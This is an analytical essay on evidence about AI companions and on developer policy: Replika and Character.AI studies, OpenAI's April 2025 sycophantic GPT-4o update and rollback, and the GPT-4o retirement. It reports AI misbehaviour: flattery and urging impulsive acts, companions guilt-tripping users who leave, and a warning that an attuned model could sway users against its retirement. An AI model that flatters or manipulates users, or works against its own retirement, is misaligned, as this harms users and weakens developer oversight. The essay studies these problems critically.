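### A Reddit comparison and 18 interviews

Triangulation means checking one claim with several methods whose errors have different causes. If interviews and chat logs agree, embarrassment or faulty memory is less likely to have produced the result, since neither affects a log. Disagreement can be more useful, because it may show that the methods measured different things.

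*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* combines 18 interviews with a quasi-experiment, which compares groups that were not randomly assigned. The researchers identified Replika users on Reddit by phrases such as "my Replika". They collected everything each person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in a Replika forum. For comparison, they used people who posted about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people who posted about voice assistants, and people from forums about films and cute animals.

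The researchers then matched 1,984 Replika users with people who had been similarly active, used similar words and shown similar signs of distress beforehand. Compared with all three comparison groups, the Replika users' posts came to express more loneliness and more suicidal thoughts. The extra increase in loneliness was 63% to 106% in relative terms, but only about half a percentage point of posts in the difference-in-differences analysis. In the paper's main table, the Replika users' loneliness measure changed by only 0.03, while those of the comparison groups fell by 0.30 to 0.47. Saying that Replika users became twice as lonely would therefore be misleading.

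In the interviews, people who used Replika, Character.AI and similar apps mostly described finding comfort in them, for the same reasons people gave in other interview studies. One woman said the characters helped her cope with loneliness. Participants also described relying on the apps too much and withdrawing from other people. The researchers suggest that the comfort helps explain another change in the Reddit data, an increase in words about relationships.

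The interviews also suggest another explanation for the loneliness result. If a companion gives people practice in talking about their feelings, they may write about loneliness more openly without being any lonelier. Joining a Replika forum could have a similar effect, since it gives people a new place where loneliness is a normal subject. Researchers could check this by excluding all posts in Replika forums. If the increase disappeared, the original result would be poor evidence that Replika had made anyone lonelier.

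The Reddit data treats someone's first post in a Replika forum as the date they started using the app, though they could have started long before. The posts used to identify users begin in January 2023, and a month later the forums filled with people upset that an update had removed erotic roleplay. An existing user who first posted that February would be counted as a new user just after losing part of the app. If there were many such users, the quasi-experiment partly measures the harm of taking a companion away.

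### Three counts of companionship on Character.AI

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *Rise of AI Companions* (2025) present the same Stanford survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. When participants had to choose one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship. When they described their relationship with their favorite chatbot in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that software classified as companionship.

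The first two figures come from the same people, so the difference between them must come from the questions. Someone can use Character.AI mainly for fun and still think of a character as a friend, and 41.4% of participants described relationships that fitted more than one category. Asking for a main use therefore misses many relationships, although some people may also use "friend" loosely.

The step from 51.0% to 92.9% has more possible causes. Only about one participant in five donated chats, and those who did may have used the app differently. A single conversation was enough for a donor to be counted, and donors supplied about 20 each. The software also labeled conversations by their content, which may differ from what they meant to the user. Among donors who said they mainly wanted entertainment, about 79% had romantic chats. Many of them could have been writing a love story, and Zhang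 and colleagues note that companion-like talk can be part of roleplay. The logs show that people underreport this kind of conversation when asked only for their main use, but that doesn't establish that nine in ten users have a relationship with a chatbot.

The paper also reports that 47.8% of people who had not chosen companionship as their main use had a companionship conversation, which doesn't fit its other figures. For 92.9% of all donors to have had one, at least 86% of donors would have had to choose companionship as their main use, which is very unlikely when only 11.8% of participants did. Readers should probably ignore the 47.8%.

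The choice of measure also affects the apparent link between social support and companionship use. People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to choose companionship as their main use. The estimated link was the same size but less certain in the free-text measure, and in the chats it was close to zero, with a wide margin of error. These results are compatible, but a reader who saw only the first would be too confident that people with few friends are the ones who form these relationships.

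### Combining evidence that overlaps

Suppose that a developer suspects its companion's pleas to stay are keeping users online longer than they want. It starts with a probability of 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Interviewees say that this happens to them, and the developer judges the likelihood ratio to be 3. Chat logs then show long sessions after such pleas, with a ratio of 4. If the two sources are independent, it can multiply both ratios:

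*3/7 × 3 × 4 = 36/7, or about 84%*

Now suppose that the interviewees and the people who donated logs came from the same forum, where members often complain about being unable to stop. The logs are then weaker evidence for the claim. The ratio of 4 might have come from assuming that logs like these would appear 60% of the time if the claim were true of users in general and 15% of the time if it were false. But the interviews have already shown that this forum attracts people who stay longer than they want, so its members' logs might look like this 40% of the time even if the claim were false for most users. The ratio would then be 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5.

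| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| After the interviews (ratio 3) | 9 to 7 | 56% |
| After independent logs (ratio 4) | 36 to 7 | 84% |
| After logs from the same forum (ratio 1.5) | 13.5 to 7 | 66% |

The second ratio should measure how surprising the logs are to someone who has already heard the interviews. The figure of 1.5 is a guess, and a developer that can't estimate the overlap should try several values. Here, values from 1 to 4 give results between 56% and 84%. If the developer would act at 84% but not at 56%, it should recruit some people from outside the forum before deciding.

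Overlap can be hard to spot, as it was with the reports from the Human Line support group. Ms. A's story also appears in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* and in Live Science, so someone who had read all three accounts might mistake one patient for three. Jutla's comment adds a second opinion, but about the same patient. The two Replika studies also overlap, since both draw on Reddit's Replika forums in early 2023, and *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* recruited interviewees partly on such forums. If studies using three different methods all found that Replika users were distressed, their agreement would therefore be weaker evidence than it might seem.

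### What to do when sources conflict

Many conflicts disappear when a reader checks whether the sources are about the same claim. A woman who says that Replika helps her cope with loneliness isn't claiming to be less lonely than similar people who never used it. Her statement and the Reddit comparison could both be right.

The 18 interviewees were US adults who had answered a recruitment notice, and many used several companion apps, whereas the Reddit users had written publicly about "my Replika". The researchers recruited the interviewees in spring 2025, two years after the update that upset many of the Reddit users. Someone could therefore find comfort in a Replika that had driven an earlier user to despair.

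A change of model is easy to overlook because the product's name may stay the same. Ms. A used "ChatGPT" both times, but it ran on GPT-4o before her first episode and GPT-5 before her second. A report of flattery from the first period and a report of resistance from the second could both be accurate. Readers should check the model and date of each conversation, and treat a source that gives neither as weak evidence about the current product.

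If the sources still disagree after these checks, a reader can ask which known error could have biased each one in the direction it went. Gratitude could make interviewees overstate the comfort, and a new habit of disclosure could make Reddit users look lonelier. The best next step is to find evidence that would distinguish between the competing explanations. For example, researchers could give new users a private loneliness questionnaire every month and compare their scores with their public posts. If people wrote more about loneliness while their scores stayed level, disclosure would be the better explanation.

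Until someone does this, averaging a report of benefit and a report of harm into "no effect" would be wrong, because they may describe different users.

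## Using the evidence to set model behavior policy

Developers often have to make decisions when their evidence conflicts. In April 2025, OpenAI was about to update GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and had tried several candidate versions on small groups of users (A/B testing). According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), users preferred one candidate's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. That candidate also did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on prepared problems and conversations. But some of the experts who test each new model by hand said this one "felt" slightly off.

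OpenAI released the new version anyway, finishing on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. The model also fueled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

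OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention to the testers, and it promised to block future launches when qualitative signals indicate a problem with a model's behavior, even if A/B tests look good.

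### How much a tester's unease is worth

The promise is reasonable, but it rests on one case, which OpenAI examined because it went wrong. The company doesn't say how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, and this could have happened many times. Lambert (2025) writes in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that odd models are common in AI development and that people can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad.

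It is also unclear how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be biased, since OpenAI has a reason to describe the warning as vague and the employees who gave it have a reason to remember it as clear. The dated Slack messages would show which account is more accurate.

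The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports whether testers had objected to that version. If they hadn't, then testers caught the problem in one version and missed it in the other.

A warning from testers is less informative if they often feel uneasy about good updates too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one update in ten is bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 30% of good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag 8 of the 10 bad ones and 27 of the 90 good ones, so a flagged update would have a 23% chance of being bad. If testers felt uneasy about 60% of good updates, that chance would fall to 13%. OpenAI could estimate the real figures by having testers write down a verdict before every launch and comparing the verdicts with what happened.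 It would need to release some flagged updates to a small group of users to find out whether the warnings were right.

The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting the results of automated tests and A/B tests ahead of the testers' impressions (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). The A/B test measured which version users liked over a short period, and short-term ratings can overstate lasting approval. The company had no measurement of whether the model was flattering people, so the testers' impressions were the only evidence of it. This case doesn't show that impressions are generally better than numbers.

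### Matching the evidence to the action

Weak evidence can justify a cheap action, so a developer doesn't have to choose between ignoring an account and rewriting its policy. OpenAI's own history provides an example of each step:

| Evidence | What it justifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One credible account | Looking into it | Emails to OpenAI's leaders in March 2025 about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT |
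| A recurring pattern | A new test | Forum posts by distressed Replika users in 2020 |
| A mechanism confirmed in logs | A reversible change | New instructions for GPT-4o two days after the April release |
| A controlled study | A policy that depends on the average effect | The four-week trial with MIT that followed testers' reactions to a new voice |

Altman received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. He forwarded the emails and asked colleagues to investigate, which was the right first step. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it had no good way to find similar cases.

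In 2020, Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and some of its users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to help them manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, was alarmed that people trusted the model at such times. She asked it about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. The posts alone could not have established this, but she used them to decide what to test.

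Developers need to define emotional reliance before they can test models for it. OpenAI added it to its standard safety tests for new models in October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the concern as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people at the time, showed possible signs of heightened attachment. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, automated graders judged that the updated GPT-5 followed the company's rules 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version.

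Those scores measure whether the model replied as OpenAI wanted, not whether users were better off afterward. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the definition of a good reply is open to dispute.

ChatGPT's flattery in April was easy to confirm because anyone could type in a silly business idea and read the answer. OpenAI later worked out the likely causes in training, but it didn't need to know them before changing the instructions, a change it could easily reverse. Claims about users' lives are harder to confirm. In 2024, testers of a new, more humanlike voice told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI responded by studying users' emotional well-being with MIT, and the trial found no significant effect of voice. Withdrawing the voice because of the testers' remarks would have removed something people enjoyed for no clear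 benefit.

### The threshold for acting

A developer can also calculate how likely harm must be before a change is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that a behavior is harmful, *B* the cost of changing it if it is harmless, and *H* the cost of keeping it if it is harmful. If the developer changes the behavior, it pays *B* only if the behavior was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *B*. If it keeps the behavior, the expected cost is *p* × *H*. Changing is better when:

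*p × H > (1 − p) × B*

*p × (B + H) > B*

*p > B ÷ (B + H)*

Only the ratio of *B* to *H* matters, so the developer can set *H* at 10 and estimate *B* relative to it. If *B* is 1, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. If *B* is 5, it is 5 ÷ 15, or about 33%. Both thresholds are below 50%, so a developer can be right to change a behavior that is probably harmless.

This supports OpenAI's promise to listen to its testers. If delaying a good update does a tenth as much harm as releasing a bad one, even a 13% chance that the update is bad justifies a delay. But the harm from a delay grows over time. OpenAI went back to the March version rather than an earlier one because it didn't want to lose that version's improvements in math, science and coding.

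A single account can also be enough under the formula. If an AI companion threatens suicide when a user tries to leave, the harm could be a thousand times worse than the downside of preventing such threats. The threshold would then fall to about 0.1%, and one genuine screenshot is easily enough to meet it.

For less serious harms, a developer can calculate how much evidence it needs before acting. It should act when the odds of harm exceed *B* to *H*. Suppose it starts with a 2% chance that a behavior is harmful, or odds of 1 to 49. It then needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 5 if *B* is 1, and about 25 if *B* is 5.

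All of this assumes that the change would remove the harm entirely. If it would remove only half, the developer should halve *H*, which raises the two thresholds from 9% and 33% to 17% and 50%. The developer also chooses the values of *H* and *B*, and may count lost revenue as part of *B*. Writing these values down at least allows someone else to challenge them.

### Applying it to guilt-inducing farewells

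The diary study of 16 young adults found that some companions plead with users who say goodbye. Users would lose little if the developer replaced the plea with a friendly goodbye. Some may enjoy a companion that misses them, but they would still have the companion. If the benefit they would lose (*B*) is 1 and the harm of being kept online against their wishes (*H*) is 10, the developer should replace the pleas if there is more than a 9% chance that they cause this harm.

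The developer in the earlier example suspected this. Its estimate was 30% before it collected any evidence, which was already above the threshold, and rose to 66% after it heard interviews and read logs from the same forum. Better evidence would still help it judge how serious the problem is, but it has no reason to leave the pleas in place while it gathers that evidence.

A different developer might run a roleplay app whose users write clingy characters on purpose. If *B* is 5 for that app, the threshold is 33%. The developer could reduce the loss to these users by removing pleas only by default and letting adults turn them back on for a particular character.

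### Withdrawing a model people love

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Within hours, thousands of people posted petitions and testimonials. One wrote that they had no chance to say goodbye to Hugh, their "best AI friend". Another had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days.

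In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional or sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI described this as a safety measure, but users complained that a different model was answering in GPT-4o's place. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and it did.

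OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. Their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. After those improvements, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The campaigners disputed that figure. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a petition objecting that the system switched people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could not choose GPT-4o. This is a selection effect, because the figure counts users who had no choice. If, say, only 5% of users could choose the model, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice, which is still a small minority but 20 times the published figure.

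The campaign continued after the retirement. On February 28, more than 30 people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. By October 11, the largest petition had 23,930 signatures. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it independently, or at least to promise not to delete them. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had not responded. Developers could still use some versions through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date for those versions.

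A developer might well retire a model for safety reasons, though OpenAI did not give safety as its reason for the retirement in January. The Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult mental health conversations judged that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. Together, the cases and the clinicians' ratings make it likely that GPT-4o handled some vulnerable people worse than GPT-5, though the cases can't show how often GPT-4o caused a crisis.

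The threshold for a retirement is higher than for a farewell message, partly because *B* is larger. There is also a flaw in applying the formula unchanged. It assumes that changing a harmful behavior costs nothing, whereas people grieve for a model whether or not it was harming them. The developer therefore pays *B* in either case, and retirement is better only when:

*p × H > B, so p > B ÷ H*

With *B* at 5 and *H* at 10, the threshold is 50% rather than 33%. If *B* is as large as *H*, harm alone never justifies retirement, and the developer should look for a less drastic option, such as closing the model to new users, or routing only the most dangerous conversations to a safer model and telling users when it does so.

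A developer can also reduce *B* by making the loss less final. In November 2025, according to 量子位, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. When it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, paying users could still talk to the model. Storing a model doesn't comfort someone who can't use it, but it allows a company to reverse its decision to retire the model.

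### Evidence and the right to be consulted

When a user writes that GPT-4o saved them from depression, the post can be evidence about what the model did, though a reader should give it less weight because the user wants the model back. It can also be a request to have a say in a decision that will affect the user's life, and the user's stake in that decision strengthens their claim to be consulted.

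The campaigners seem to have wanted both accountability from OpenAI and access to GPT-4o. Wu found that 46% of the posts that made a demand asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, while 42% asked for access to the model. Only about 1% asked for compensation or other redress. These figures are rough, because a language model sorted the posts and Wu had not yet checked its labels for demands. They also count posts rather than people, and each account wrote about ten posts on average.

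The wording of posts from August 2025 suggests that the way OpenAI made the change caused some of the anger. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, about 52% of posts that used words such as "forced" also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Posts with such words were no more likely to express grief. There were only 31 of them, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the pattern fits the idea that losing a companion and having no say in the loss are separate complaints.

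A developer can address the second complaint even if it rejects the first. It can announce a model's retirement well in advance, give its reasons, invite objections before the decision is final, and help people save their conversations. The user with the creative business deserved some notice whether or not GPT-4o was better than GPT-5 at creative work.

Consulting people doesn't give them a veto. The families suing OpenAI and the users who left because the model frightened them have a stake, as do campaigners. A company that consults only the people campaigning under a hashtag will miss those families and former users, so it should also invite a random sample of current and former users.

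*Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can influence people to oppose its retirement. If this is right, a model's popularity is poor evidence that it is good for its users. But people also defend friends and doctors who have helped them, so users' loyalty to a model doesn't show that they were manipulated. Asking the same users again after several months without the model would be more informative.

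### What developers' policies say about reliance

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version added a section called "Respect real-world ties". In an announcement quoted in *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, OpenAI's Jason Wolfe said the section is meant to keep people connected to the wider world and to avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. The section is "root-level", so neither users nor companies building on the model can override it.

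*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post by an OpenAI employee, describes a default personality that is warm but doesn't seek an emotional bond with the user. In one of the company's sample conversations, a user says they like talking to AI more than to people. The model thanks them, says it is there to add to what the user gets from people, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. For users under 18, OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* puts safety first and encourages offline relationships.

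Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Claude may give emotional support to someone who depends on it, while showing that it cares whether they have other sources of support. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it improves their lives.

Ayrin's case shows how the two standards could differ. A developer applying OpenAI's standard would ask whether spending 56 hours a week with Leo harmed her marriage, her studies or her health, while one applying Anthropic's would ask whether she endorsed spending her time that way. In the summer of 2024 she might well have said yes, but a year later she had canceled her subscription, so a user's endorsement can change. Outsiders could also have misjudged how much the relationship was harming her, since it led her to a forum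 where she made friends.

Neither standard suits a company that sells emotional connection, because its companion app has to seek that connection. The company can still promise not to obstruct users who want to leave.

A written policy also only partly determines a model's behavior. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that the company intends to optimize responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The two aims are compatible if more people come because the product helps them. But the flattering update in April also increased the number of people who came back each day, so a developer pursuing such a goal needs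 a separate test of whether users benefit.

### Protecting users or respecting their choices

OpenAI's staff argued over companionship as early as 2020. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the company's model, while some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The company parted ways with Replika and in 2021 banned developers from using its tools for adult content. By October 2025, it planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, on the principle of treating adults like adults.

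People who favor protection argue that a user's choice should count for less when the product has shaped it. A model trained on users' approval learns to say what makes them come back, and someone becoming delusional may be the last to notice. Mental health professionals told the Times that people prone to delusional thinking, who are especially vulnerable to constant validation, could make up 5% to 15% of the population. A default setting affects all of them who use the product, including those who would never have looked for a companion.

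People who favor choice reply that most users are not in crisis and that a company knows little about their lives. One campaigner compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who pulls away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants. Restrictions can also fail the people they are meant to protect. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions before GPT-4o's retirement. Those versions presumably lack some of OpenAI's safeguards, and nobody at the company will see if something goes wrong.

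The two sides disagree less about particular behaviors than about companionship in general. Removing a plea that makes a user feel guilty about leaving both protects and respects her, because the plea interferes with a choice she has already made. So does removing flattery that she mistakes for an honest opinion. But a developer that removes warmth an adult has knowingly chosen overrides her judgment, so it should first have good evidence of serious harm, and her attachment alone is not such evidence.

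The hardest case is a contented adult who has let other relationships lapse and says he prefers his AI companion. Trials can't settle whether his life is going well. A reasonable policy would let him continue, have the model answer honestly if he asks whether it can care about him, and make sure it never discourages him from seeing other people. If his logs showed he had tried to cut back and the companion had talked him out of it, the developer would have a much stronger case for intervening.

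### Recording the decision

A developer that writes down its reasons for a policy can check them later, and other people can find the weak point in the reasoning. The record should fit on a page. The example below uses the invented figures for farewells.

| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence that names the behavior, the users and the kind of claim | When adults say goodbye, the companion's pleas keep some of them online longer than they want |
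| Sources | Each source, with its date, the model version and any overlap | Interviews and donated chat logs from this spring, all on the current model and all from one forum |
| Corrections | Who is missing, who has a motive to misreport, and how much each source was discounted | Casual users are missing; the logs count for 1.5 instead of 4 because they share a forum with the interviews |
| Confidence | A probability and a plausible range | 66%, with a range of 56% to 84% |
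| Action | The two costs, the threshold, and the mildest step that would work | *B* = 1, *H* = 10, threshold 9%; use a friendly goodbye and keep the old version on file |
| Reversal | The result that would change the decision, and the date to look for it | In a three-month randomized comparison, users without pleas overstay just as often, and more of them find the companion cold |

The developer should fill in the last entry before making the change, because afterward it will be tempted to read any result as a success. It should also calculate how far off its estimates of *B* and *H* would have to be to change the decision. At 66%, keeping the pleas would be right only if a needless change did nearly twice as much harm as leaving harmful pleas in place, so the team can act without agreeing on exact values.
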